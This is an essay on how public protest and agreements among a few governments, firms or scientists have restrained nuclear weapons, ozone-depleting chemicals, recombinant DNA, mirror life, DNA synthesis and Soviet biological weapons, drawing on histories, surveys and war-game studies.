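In 1954 the Castle Bravo test dropped fallout on Marshall Islanders and on the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died that September. More than 30 million people in Japan signed petitions against nuclear weapons. In other countries, parents worried about strontium-90, a radioactive product of the explosions that reached children's bones through milk. In 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition against testing signed by more than 9,000 scientists.

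Wittner's three-volume history, *The Struggle Against the Bomb*, uses government archives to show that leaders noticed public opposition to nuclear weapons. He cites President Eisenhower telling advisers in 1958 that world opinion was more powerful than thermonuclear weapons in obliging the United States to follow certain policies. That autumn the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing while they negotiated. Jeffrey Knopf's *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998) also concludes that activism helped persuade the US government to negotiate. Knopf argues that activists can do this by threatening politicians with the loss of votes, by strengthening one side when the elite is already divided, and by supplying ideas that officials take up.

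Protest did not keep the talks on course, however. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States followed. The treaty came only after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened both governments. President Kennedy also hoped that a ban would slow the spread of nuclear weapons, especially to China, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was quarrelling with the Chinese. In July 1963 three governments agreed on the text in less than two weeks.

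Scientists had some influence that did not depend on public protest. Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) traces how American and Soviet scientists who met privately, especially at the Pugwash conferences, took proposals back to their governments. One proposal was to place sealed, unmanned earthquake detectors on Soviet territory, so that fewer foreign inspectors would be needed to check for underground explosions. Khrushchev accepted a few detectors, but the two sides never agreed on the number of inspections. The 1963 test ban treaty therefore banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

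That outcome fits the protesters' main complaint rather well. Fallout frightened the public, and the treaty nearly ended it. No state has tested in the atmosphere since China did in 1980. The treaty restricted weapons programmes much less, and the United States carried out more tests after it than before. Protest seems to have influenced what leaders were willing to give up, while the timing owed more to the Cuban missile crisis and to Kennedy and Khrushchev themselves.

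Kennedy then had to persuade the public. The treaty needed two-thirds of the Senate, and he told supporters in August that letters to Congress were running heavily against it. He encouraged a citizens' committee, organised by the magazine editor Norman Cousins, to campaign for ratification. By September polls showed about 80 per cent of Americans in favour, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. This roughly fits the argument in Peace Research Center Prague's *New article on public support for arms control* that people know little about such technical treaties and so take their cues from politicians and experts. But Cousins had campaigned against testing for years and had also carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev, so it is hard to say whether his success counts for the movement or for the elite.

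### The freeze movement and the INF Treaty

In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American arms-control researcher, called on the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Her proposal for a "freeze" led to one of the largest protest movements in American history. About a million people demonstrated in New York on 12 June 1982, and that autumn voters approved a freeze in eight of the nine states that held a referendum on it. In Western Europe, huge crowds protested against an American plan to station new medium-range missiles there.

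President Reagan took office as a critic of earlier arms-control treaties. In November 1981, as the European protests grew, he offered to cancel the new missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped its own medium-range ones. In April 1982 he said that nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought, and that he was with those who protested against it. Talks on long-range weapons began that June. Knopf and Wittner see these moves as partly a response to the movement. Some officials apparently liked the 1981 offer because they expected Moscow to refuse it, which would make it more a concession to public opinion than an attempt to disarm.

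Moscow did refuse, and the movement failed to get what it had asked for. The American missiles began arriving in Europe in November 1983, Soviet negotiators walked out, and a year later Reagan won 49 of the 50 states. Judged only by events through 1984, protest looks fairly ineffective.

The Soviet leadership changed in March 1985, when the Politburo, a committee of about a dozen men, chose Mikhail Gorbachev as leader. No protest movement had any part in the choice. At first Gorbachev refused to sign a separate agreement on medium-range missiles unless Reagan limited his plan for a space-based missile defence. He dropped that condition in February 1987. The two leaders signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty that December, and their governments destroyed 2,692 missiles under it.

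Evangelista argues that scientists helped change Gorbachev's mind. Soviet physicists, some in regular contact with American colleagues, told him that the Soviet Union could counter a space defence cheaply, so it did not need to make the missile agreement conditional on limits to such a defence. In Evangelista's account, outsiders struggled to be heard in the centralised Soviet system, but an idea that reached the top could become policy quickly. The American system was more open to outsiders, but many people in it could block their proposals. Wittner adds that Gorbachev openly credited doctors', scientists' and antiwar organisations with contributing to his "new thinking", a phrase that recalls one Einstein used in 1946.

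Reagan's defenders say instead that the Soviet Union agreed to the 1987 treaty because its economy was failing and the West had gone ahead with its missiles. If the protests had kept American missiles out of Europe, they argue, Moscow would not have given up its own, so successful protest would have done harm. This is a serious objection to the movement's demands in Europe. But the terms Gorbachev accepted in 1987 were close to those Reagan had offered in 1981, when he needed to answer the protesters. The movement may therefore have helped produce an offer that only a change in the Soviet elite could turn into a treaty.

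Little of this structure remains in late 2026. The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of violating it. New START has expired, and no treaty has replaced it. The 1996 treaty to ban all nuclear tests has never entered into force, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. A treaty banning nuclear weapons altogether has been in force since 2021, but no nuclear-armed state has joined. The end of New START drew no protest on the scale of 1982 and no movement like the freeze in either the United States or Russia.

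### Would the public stop a president?

The two treaties limited weapons but did not determine whether a president would use one in a war. If public revulsion is what holds leaders back, one would expect most people to reject a nuclear strike even when it offered a military advantage.

In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) tested whether a sample of Americans held a taboo against using nuclear weapons. Participants read a mock news story about a plan to destroy an al-Qaeda nuclear laboratory in Syria, with varying odds of success for nuclear and conventional strikes. When both were equally likely to succeed, fewer than one in five participants preferred the nuclear strike. When the conventional strike was half as likely to succeed as the nuclear one, about half did. Opponents of nuclear use seemed to fear mainly that it would set a precedent other countries might follow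 against the United States or its allies, which is more a practical worry than a taboo.

In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, Sagan and Valentino (2017) then gave a representative sample of Americans, surveyed in July 2015, a choice resembling President Truman's in 1945. The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives* (2017) describes the scenario. Iran kills 2,403 Americans in an attack on an aircraft carrier, the United States invades, and the war reaches a stalemate after 10,000 US soldiers have died. The president can continue towards Tehran and lose 20,000 more soldiers, or bomb the city of Mashhad to shock Iran into surrendering.

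Each participant read one of three versions of the bombing. In the first, a conventional attack would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, and 67 per cent preferred it to the invasion. In the second, a nuclear weapon would kill the same number, and 55.6 per cent preferred it. In the third, a nuclear weapon would kill two million, and 47.7 per cent still preferred it. Of those who read each nuclear version, just over 59 per cent said they would approve if the president ordered the strike.

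The first two versions differ only in the weapon, and the gap of about 11 percentage points between them shows a real but small aversion to the bomb being nuclear. Killing twenty times as many civilians reduced support by only a further 8 points. If deaths were all that counted, a person who preferred the bombing in the third version would be valuing an Iranian civilian at less than a hundredth of an American soldier. That is far below the weight at which the imaginary government in the earlier arms-race example would hold back at even odds.

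Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president's use of nuclear weapons* (2017) reports that people who believed in retribution were more likely to support a hypothetical nuclear strike on Iran. A large majority of the strike's supporters held the Iranian people partly responsible because they had not overthrown their government. Women were at least as willing as men to support it. In a 2015 poll, only 46 per cent of Americans thought the atomic bombing of Japan had been right, down from 85 per cent in 1945, but that poll did not remind them of the soldiers who might have died in an invasion.

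Public attitudes to nuclear weapons vary by country and by the question asked. Inkstick's *Left Unresolved Part II* describes a survey in two European countries in which no more than 24 per cent supported nuclear use by NATO in any of four scenarios. According to Inkstick's *Israel and the Nuclear Norm*, 85 per cent of Central and Eastern Europeans said in March 2022 that using nuclear weapons could never be morally justified, while Israelis in an experiment strongly supported their use when facing a threat. Peace Research Center Prague's *New publication* reports that Russian public support for nuclear strikes on NATO countries stayed stable after the invasion of Ukraine, despite threats from officials. Schwartz (2024) found that Americans judge nuclear use more harshly by an adversary than by their own government. Herzog, Baron and Gibbons found in 2022 that 65 per cent of Americans wanted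 to abolish nuclear weapons by treaty, though many people who want abolition would evidently still support using the weapons in some circumstances.

These surveys cast doubt on the idea that majority disapproval has kept presidents from using nuclear weapons. They are weaker evidence about protest, because a representative sample measures what typical people think, while a movement consists of the minority who care enough to act. Even if 59 per cent approved of a strike, tens of millions of Americans would not, and a president could still expect very large demonstrations.

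### What officials did in war games

If the public would often allow a nuclear strike, restraint may depend on the people who would order it. *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (Pauly, 2018) examines the records of 26 war games held between 1958 and 1972, in which senior American officials and officers acted out crises and then discussed what they had done. The players generally chose not to launch nuclear weapons. Ludvik (2019) points out in *Article Review 120* that students who played similar games at Stanford University in the 1960s were much less cautious.

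In the games Pauly studied, players cited fear of retaliation or escalation in twelve, doubts that nuclear weapons would be useful in nine, worry about reputation in eight, ethical reasons in only three, and worry about setting a precedent in one. Ludvik takes this as evidence against a strong taboo among policymakers. He also thinks that about a quarter of Pauly's classifications are debatable, and that some games are hard to interpret because the published material hardly describes them. For example, if a game about a crisis in Poland gave NATO no reason to fight, it would not be surprising that the players didn't use nuclear weapons.

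Officials may also have had moral reasons they did not express in moral terms. A colonel who wants to look hard-headed in front of colleagues might say that a strike "would not be useful" when he also finds it repellent. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) describes games at the RAND Corporation, a US military research institute, in the early 1950s. The mathematicians who played were quick to launch nuclear weapons while the social scientists held back, so expertise did not guarantee caution.

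More recent experiments put similar questions to officials and the public. Logan (2025), in *Elite–Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons*, found US officers and strategists significantly more reluctant than ordinary Americans to support nuclear use. *Elite-Public Gaps in Attitudes to Nuclear Weapons* also reports important differences between German citizens and members of parliament. But Logan found that members of the public who knew or cared more about nuclear weapons answered more like the officers and strategists. This offers some support for Einstein's campaign to inform people. However, people who read about nuclear weapons may have been more cautious to begin with, so Logan's comparison cannot show that teaching people would change their answers.

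Public opinion also influences officials. *Atomic Responsiveness* (Smetana, Sukin and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that gave British members of parliament and British and American government employees different information about how much public support a strike had. In a scenario where Iran had used chemical weapons, high public support made them more willing to endorse a nuclear response. *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (Peace Research Center Prague, 2025) reports that when North Korea had already used a nuclear weapon, the information affected British government employees but had no significant effect on American government employees or members of parliament. Public opinion can therefore weaken elite restraint as well as strengthen it. Together with the Iran survey, this is worrying because the public might be most willing to approve a nuclear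 strike in the same wars where a president was most tempted to order one.

All of this evidence comes from hypothetical choices. Because survey experiments use random assignment, they are good for measuring how a detail, such as whether the bomb is nuclear, changes people's answers, but they can't establish how many people would approve in a real war. Sagan and Valentino consider their test conservative, because a survey cannot recreate the urgency and emotion of 1945. But it could also overstate approval, because participants knew exactly how many soldiers would die in an invasion, which no president does, and nobody would die because of their answers. Michaels (2024), in *Politically unthinkable?*, asks why nuclear use happens in scenarios and not in practice, and suspects that scenarios leave out the political difficulty of being the first to do it.

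War games have the advantage of using the right people. During the Cuban crisis, John McNaughton, a Pentagon official, remarked on how realistic the games he had recently played were. But the players knew they would go home afterwards. Choices also vary a good deal even within the same scenario. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports experiments with versions of the Iran story and concludes that people have no general approach to nuclear weapons in war, and that much depends on the context and the individual.

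### How much depended on one person?

According to H-Diplo/RJISSF's *Policy Roundtable II-5* (2023), Reid Pauly and Rose McDermott argue that the outcome of a nuclear crisis depends heavily on the character and state of mind of individual leaders. Two famous incidents suggest it could depend on people well below the leaders.

On 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, US destroyers dropped small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to the surface. The Americans did not know it carried a nuclear torpedo. The crew had lost contact with Moscow and were suffering from intense heat. Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, later said that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have begun and ordered his men to prepare the torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be travelling on the submarine, helped calm him down.

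Other submariners have questioned Orlov's story, and historians disagree about whether a launch needed Arkhipov's consent, as popular versions claim. In 1997, Arkhipov gave a different account, in which the most dangerous moment came after the submarine had surfaced. He said American aircraft flew low over it and fired nearby, which the captain could have taken for an attack. In all the accounts, the captain was under great strain and had a nuclear weapon, but they differ on how close he came to firing it.

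The second incident took place on 26 September 1983, a few weeks after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner. Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre when its computers reported one American missile and then four more. He told his superiors it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and he did not fully trust the new satellite system. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had apparently caused the false reports.

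Petrov's job was to report, and other people would have decided what to do. Russian officials have since said that a launch would have required confirmation from other sources, such as ground radar. The arms-control researcher Pavel Podvig also doubts that Soviet leaders would have launched on a satellite warning alone. But those leaders were old, ill and afraid of a surprise attack, and they would have had only minutes to decide.

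How much Petrov mattered depends on what his superiors would have done if he had reported a real attack. Suppose that half the officers who could have been on duty would have reported one, and that the leadership would then have launched one time in fifty. Then having Petrov there instead of an average officer removed a 1 per cent chance of nuclear war. If the leadership would have launched half the time, he removed a 25 per cent chance. Even the lower risk is serious if such alarms recur, because twenty of them would carry an 18 per cent chance of war in total.

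A second, independent warning system would reduce that risk, and so would choosing duty officers who stay calm and doubt their instruments. Neither measure would require the public to change. It is also unclear whether the quality that mattered in Petrov was a moral one. An officer who cared just as much about human life but trusted the satellite might have reported an attack.

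## When has agreement among a few been enough?

The nuclear record does not show how much of the restraint came from agreement and how much from fear or luck. The evidence from other technologies is clearer, because a few governments, companies or scientists made an explicit agreement and outsiders could later check whether they kept it.

### The ozone treaty

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are synthetic gases that companies once used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam. In 1974 the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina proposed that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which protects the Earth from ultraviolet light. Losing ozone would cause more skin cancer and cataracts.

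Hundreds of millions of people used CFCs, but few companies made them. According to Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (2005), thirteen producers from around the world helped found two joint programmes for testing substitutes. DuPont, the largest, made 20 to 25 per cent of the world's supply, according to the newsletter writer Peter Montague. The firms that bought CFCs ranged from small repair shops to large electronics manufacturers, and Falkner thinks they were too varied to act together. Governments could avoid this problem by regulating the producers.

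In September 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to halve CFC use by the end of the century, and they later agreed to phase it out completely. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) that the United States pushed for the Montreal Protocol mainly because it expected to gain. He reproduces these estimates by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), in billions of 1985 dollars.

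| | United States acts alone | All parties carry out the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits to the United States | 1,373 | 3,575 |
| Costs to the United States | 21 | 21 |
| Net benefits | 1,352 | 3,554 |

On these figures, each dollar the United States spent would bring it 65 dollars of benefit if it acted alone and 170 if every country joined. The United States would therefore gain from cutting CFCs even if no other country did, so it did not face a prisoner's dilemma. It still had a strong reason to want a treaty. The EPA expected 50 per cent of the ozone layer to be gone by 2100 without controls, and 49 per cent if only the United States acted, because other countries would be producing most of the CFCs by then. With the treaty, it expected a loss of 1.2 per cent.

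The estimates counted skin cancer deaths up to 2165 and discounted the distant ones at a fairly low rate. Sunstein acknowledges that this choice implies some altruism towards future generations, though only of Americans. Daniel Magraw, in a comment on the 2008 version of Sunstein's article, criticises cost-benefit analysis as unreliable. But Sunstein's explanation requires only that officials at the time believed the estimates, and he has some evidence that they did. The president's economic advisers reached a similar conclusion in a study that a participant in the administration's debates described as a major break.

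The producers also had less to lose than they had claimed. DuPont had spent about $70 million researching CFC substitutes in the late 1970s. In 1986 it restarted that research and endorsed international limits, which ended the industry's united opposition. Sunstein notes that CFCs were not especially profitable, and that a worldwide phase-out would create customers for their replacements. The British government, which was close to the producer Imperial Chemical Industries, resisted strict controls for longer, but by 1990 the company also saw a commercial opportunity.

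Some countries still had reasons to stay out. The treaty therefore bans members from trading CFCs, or products containing them, with non-members, as Barrett (2008) explains in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*. A country that stayed out would be unable to sell its CFC refrigerators to members, and would lose more customers as more countries joined. The threat was believable because members would benefit from carrying it out. If they kept trading with outsiders, CFC production could move abroad and undo their cuts. Barrett says members have never had to impose the ban, because the threat was enough. Rich countries also helped pay poorer countries' compliance costs, and had contributed $2.27 billion by July 2007.

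The public's main contribution came more than a decade before the treaty. After Rowland and Molina's warning reached the news, American consumers cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half. In 1978 the EPA banned CFCs in most aerosols, and US production of CFC aerosols fell by nearly 95 per cent. This gave American companies a reason to look for substitutes and left them with less to lose from an international rule. So the 1987 agreement between a few governments and firms depended partly on what millions of shoppers had done earlier.

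Calling this population-wide moral change would be a stretch. Sunstein points out that skin cancer is easy to picture and that giving up spray cans was little hardship. People in most European countries were fairly indifferent to the ozone layer, and their governments joined anyway. American concern didn't keep official policy steady either. In 1982, members of the US negotiating team said they would not have banned aerosols if they had known in 1977 what they knew in 1982.

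### How outsiders found a breach

By 2010 every country was supposed to have stopped making CFC-11, which manufacturers had used in insulating foam. In May 2018 scientists from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and several universities reported that somebody was apparently making it again.

They could tell from the amount in the air. The atmosphere holds roughly 5 million tonnes of CFC-11 and breaks down about a fiftieth of it, or 100,000 tonnes, each year. If the total falls by only 50,000 tonnes in a year, people must have released 50,000 tonnes. Old foam and cooling equipment still leak CFC-11, but those leaks should shrink, so the total should fall faster each year. Instead, the decline slowed after 2012. NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers that will appear in Nature* (2021) gives these estimates of emissions, in thousands of tonnes a year.

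| | 2008–2012 | Elevated years | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 56 | 70 (2014–2018) | 52 |
| Eastern China | 7 | 15 (2014–2017) | 5 |

The global estimates could each be off by about 10,000 tonnes, but two independent networks of measuring stations recorded the same pattern. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) used stations downwind of China to locate the source. Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China* (2019) reports that stations in eastern Asia recorded a rise in emissions, while stations outside Asia recorded a fall. Wind modelling pointed mainly to the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

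Yang (2024), in *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements*, describes how the Environmental Investigation Agency, a non-governmental organisation, bought chemicals from Chinese suppliers and had them tested. It accused 18 companies of trading in CFC-11 or using it for foam. The agency said companies had gone back to the banned chemical to save money after the phase-out of a legal substitute raised prices.

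At a meeting in July 2018, China's delegation called the accusations baseless, but the government was already investigating. Between August and October, its inspectors visited 1,172 companies and found CFC-11 in products from ten of them. In November the delegation admitted that China's monitoring had been extremely weak. The government later gave inspectors portable detectors, set up a hotline with rewards for informants, and raised the penalties. Emissions were back to their old level by 2019, and China received no formal penalty under the treaty.

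In 2018, inspectors reported two illegal production sites that accounted for only 29.9 tonnes, whereas the campaigners had estimated emissions of over 10,000 tonnes a year. Most of the producers had probably closed or gone into hiding before anyone reached them. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (Park, Prinn and Rigby, 2021) confirms the fall in that region, but according to NOAA this fall explains only about 60 per cent of the global decrease. Nobody has identified the other sources, because large parts of the world have no suitable monitoring stations.

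This breach involved far more people than the original treaty had. China's roughly 50 licensed producers were under close inspection, but the foam industry consisted of many small firms that nobody expected to cheat. A few large companies had dominated production in 1987 because it was cheaper on a large scale, though small workshops were also capable of it. The treaty survived because CFC-11 mixes throughout the atmosphere, so scientists in other countries can measure it without anyone's permission.

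### Scientists who paused their own work

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried that an altered bacterium might escape and cause disease. Few laboratories could do such experiments at the time, and by most accounts all of them kept to the pause.

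In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to end the moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments. They recommended instead that riskier experiments have stronger containment. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this into rules for the research it funded. According to ORF Middle East, a think tank, the biosafety levels that laboratories now use worldwide also come partly from Asilomar.

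The scientists gave up little. They lost some months and expected to resume the work. Many preferred writing their own rules to having Congress write them, and lawyers at the meeting warned them that they could be liable if somebody was hurt. Once the NIH had adopted the rules, anyone who broke them risked losing a grant, and colleagues were likely to hear about the violation. In 1977 a journalist reported that a team in San Francisco had used a piece of DNA that the NIH had not yet approved for that use. The researchers said they had already destroyed the material.

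Reporters attended Asilomar, but the public had no say in the outcome. Residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, did get a say in 1976, when the city council imposed its own temporary ban on the research and asked a panel of people with no training in the field to study it. After several months of hearings, the panel recommended allowing the research with a few extra precautions. That was close to the experts' view, which is mildly encouraging about what informed citizens would decide.

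Asilomar's organisers left biological weapons off the agenda. The meeting was about accidents, and everyone there wanted to avoid them.

### The call against mirror life

Many biological molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, but life on Earth uses almost exclusively one form of each. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has yet made, would be built from the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that people, animals and plants might have little defence against such an organism, and asked colleagues not to create it and funders not to pay for it. One of them, Kate Adamala, had been working towards a mirror cell herself but stopped.

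The group included specialists who could judge the danger and others who might have created it. The American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) quotes one member, Ruslan Medzhitov, as saying that everyone needs to agree on how to proceed. In February 2025, a conference marking fifty years since Asilomar produced a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks. Nearly 100 experts signed it, according to ECOticias. Meetings followed that year in Paris and Manchester and at the US National Academies, where participants discussed which steps towards a mirror bacterium might need governing.

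The people involved largely agree about mirror organisms but disagree about the earlier steps towards building one. BBC Science Focus explains that mirror versions of proteins seem to last longer in the body and provoke less of an immune response, which could make them useful as drugs. A ban on mirror cells would barely affect drug developers, but a ban on the molecules and tools needed to build one could hinder them considerably. *Mirror Life* (2025) points to a dispute in *Nature* about where to draw the line. A brief by the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers, summarised by the United Nations University, rates the risk from mirror molecules as low and the risk from self-replicating mirror life as extraordinarily high.

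But the useful research may also bring a mirror cell closer. The UN advisers noted that laboratories had already built several of the basic parts. The World Health Organization (WHO)'s *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) lists mirror genomes and complete sets of mirror proteins as possible key precursors. A laboratory that stops just short of building a cell complies with the agreement, but its work makes it easier for another laboratory to break the agreement by building one.

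Most of the resulting rules are voluntary. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium, but The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that the UK's main public research funder only added the topic to its guidance on research open to misuse. In the same article, the biosecurity expert Paul-Enguerrand Fady says he is disappointed that no immediate moratorium followed. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, recommends starting with a code of conduct and promises from scientists and funders, which could lead to firmer government action. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) describes a panel at which Gérard Escher argued for a few clear, narrow red lines instead of a sweeping global framework.

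These proposals seem proportionate for now, because creating a mirror cell would take large sums and many specialists, and the 2024 warning estimated that it was at least a decade away. Funders can stop a project that needs their money, but they will have less control if the work becomes cheap. A single laboratory that judged the risk acceptable could then act against everyone else's advice, and such a laboratory would be harder to discover than a CFC factory. CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* says that scientists internationally have taken up the issue. Nield (2026), in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*, reports on a possible way to detect mirror organisms. Detection would be valuable, but finding an organism after it had escaped might not be enough to get rid of it.

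The public has had almost no part in this, but that has not mattered so far because hardly anyone has a reason to want a mirror bacterium.

### Companies that make DNA to order

Companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders, as Bostrom recommends, by comparing the requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and checking who the customer is. These companies are a *chokepoint* because they are the few suppliers of something that a dangerous activity needs. Advanced computer chips may provide a similar chokepoint for AI.

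Several of the largest companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed on a common standard for screening orders. The consortium says that its members have about 80 per cent of the world's capacity. An attacker who knew which companies did not screen would go to one of them, so the remaining 20 per cent matters more than its size suggests. Membership does not guarantee good screening either. In a test cleared with the FBI and published in 2024, 36 of 38 suppliers filled orders that they should have questioned.

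Screening also costs money and loses customers, and a company that skips it can charge less. Each company may therefore be willing to screen only if its competitors have to, which gives them a good reason to want a law. The United States issued voluntary guidance in 2010 and revised it in 2023. In 2024 the White House announced that federally funded scientists would have to buy from suppliers that screened. A presidential order of May 2025 called for a replacement within 90 days, but the deadline passed without one. The UK published voluntary guidance in October 2024.

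Proposals for binding rules followed. The European Commission's draft Biotech Act of December 2025 would make screening compulsory in the European Union, and a bill that Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in early 2026 would do the same in the United States. Either law would cover companies that never joined the consortium, though not those in other countries. Legislators would have to pass it, and voters have mostly ignored the subject, so they are not demanding a law but are also unlikely to punish a politician who supports one.

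Cheap machines that let a laboratory make its own DNA would weaken the chokepoint, unless governments restricted their sale as Bostrom suggests.

### A treaty that one of its sponsors broke

The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that sponsored the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972 and bans developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons. The Soviet leadership then expanded its own programme. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian producer of medicines and vaccines but secretly developed weapons. The programme employed tens of thousands of people at its height.

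Only a handful of Soviet leaders had to keep their word for the Biological Weapons Convention to succeed, and they decided not to. Many of the scientists who worked in the Soviet weapons programme later said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too. President Nixon had in fact ended the US programme in 1969, but the Soviet Union could not confirm this because the convention provided for no inspections. A government that suspected a breach could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

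In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The US government publicly raised its suspicions the next year, but some American experts, including the biologist Matthew Meselson, found the Soviet explanation plausible. Meselson's team could not investigate in Sverdlovsk until 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. It found that most victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had kept tissue samples that the security services would have confiscated, and these showed that the victims had inhaled the bacteria.

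Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was from Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute, who defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. By then the Biological Weapons Convention had been in force for seventeen years, and none of its own procedures had exposed the violation. Negotiations on adding inspections to the treaty collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspectors would miss real weapons programmes but could expose companies' secrets.

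Soviet scientists attended Asilomar less than a year after Berg's letter, while Biopreparat was being set up. The scientists at the meeting could agree to restrict their own work, but they could not bind the Soviet government, which ran its own laboratories and punished people for talking about them.

### What separates success from failure

| Case | Who had to cooperate | What restraint cost them | How others could find a breach |
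|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | A few large producers and their governments, later many small foam firms | Little, once there were substitutes | Measuring the air from abroad |
| Recombinant DNA | A small number of research groups | Months of delay | Through colleagues, funders and reporters |
| Mirror life | Laboratories able to attempt it, and their funders | Little for the cell, more for research leading to it | Mostly by following grants and publications |
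| DNA screening | Some dozens of companies | Staff time and lost orders | By placing test orders |
| Soviet biological weapons | A handful of leaders | A weapon they thought their rival was keeping | Mostly by accident or through defectors |

The number of people involved does not explain the difference. The Soviet decision involved the fewest people, while the crackdown on CFC-11 worked against an industry of small firms. The inequality from the day-care example is more informative. It compares the gain from breaking a rule, *g*, with the weight of conscience plus the expected penalty.

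For the United States in 1987, *g* was negative on the EPA's estimates, so neither conscience nor threats were needed to make it comply. For a country that might have stayed outside the treaty, *g* was probably positive but small, and the trade ban and the payments outweighed it. For the Soviet leaders, *g* seemed large because they feared being the only side without the weapons. Since the chance of discovery was low and their veto kept the formal penalty near zero, only conscience could have held them back, and it evidently didn't.

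Agreement among a few people can work when breaking it gains them little, or when outsiders can see a breach and have their own reasons to respond. Either condition can partly make up for the lack of the other. The pause on recombinant DNA research was weakly enforced, but scientists had to give up little to observe it. The foam firms had a clear reason to cheat, but atmospheric measurements revealed that they were doing so.

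### Were the successes just the easy cases?

Sceptics can fairly reply that agreement worked where most parties had good reason to act without it. Barrett himself calls the starting conditions for the ozone treaty unusually favourable, because the damage was large, substitutes were fairly cheap, and the companies that made CFCs were the best placed to make the substitutes. Gareau (2010), in *A critical review of the successful CFC phase-out*, calls the phase-out a best-case scenario for the producers and contrasts it with that of methyl bromide, a pesticide covered by the same treaty. Farmers who relied on methyl bromide had less attractive alternatives, and its phase-out had long delays.

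The record on climate change also supports the sceptics. In 1988 a conference in Toronto called for a 20 per cent cut in global carbon dioxide emissions by 2005, but Barrett reports that emissions had risen by 32 per cent by 2004. Austria, Denmark, Italy and Luxembourg each promised to meet the target, and none did. For a country acting alone, cutting emissions is expensive and mostly benefits other countries, so the cost-benefit calculation that favoured the ozone treaty weighed against emissions cuts.

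However, the ozone treaty was easy partly because of earlier action. In 1974 a treaty looked difficult. A DuPont executive told a Senate panel that the evidence was purely speculative, and European governments were still warning about costs and lost jobs in the mid-1980s. Substitutes became attractive partly because the 1978 aerosol ban and the prospect of a treaty gave companies a reason to develop them. Barrett says protecting the ozone layer looks easy only in hindsight. Before asking anyone to sign, a government facing a hard case could try to make it easier in a similar way, by paying for substitutes or building instruments to detect cheating.

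That approach has limits, because it is hard to see what substitute anyone could have offered the Soviet leaders for a secret weapon, other than proof that the Americans had given theirs up. The easy-case objection is strongest against agreements of this kind, which ban something that gives an advantage over a rival and fits inside an ordinary-looking building.

The staff of Biopreparat, the secret Soviet biological weapons program, could have exposed it without any moral change in the wider population. Ordinary Soviet citizens could not have objected to the program because they did not know about it. One senior defector was enough to give the West a detailed account. If a few of the staff had spoken out in the 1970s, the secret might not have lasted for nearly two decades.

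## Can leaders act without the public behind them?

The ozone treaty cost voters little, and hardly any of them have heard of DNA screening, so governments didn't have to persuade the public of either. But voters notice a fuel tax and can vote out whoever introduced it. Persson and Savulescu argue that a democracy cannot adopt such policies until most of its voters care more about strangers and future generations. Their argument assumes that governments need majority support, that this support has to come from altruism, and that most voters don't have enough of it.

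### Support without altruism

People can want the government to adopt a policy for many reasons besides altruism. Many American parents who backed the 1963 test ban were afraid of strontium-90 in their own children's milk. Someone may support wind farms because she dislikes importing gas, or because her party supports them.

Even a costly policy can appeal to a selfish majority if the government designs it well. Suppose five households would pay 100, 200, 300, 500 and 900 dollars a year in carbon tax. The government collects 2,000 dollars and returns 400 to each household. The three that pay the least come out ahead, so they have a selfish reason to vote for the tax, and all five have a reason to burn less fuel.

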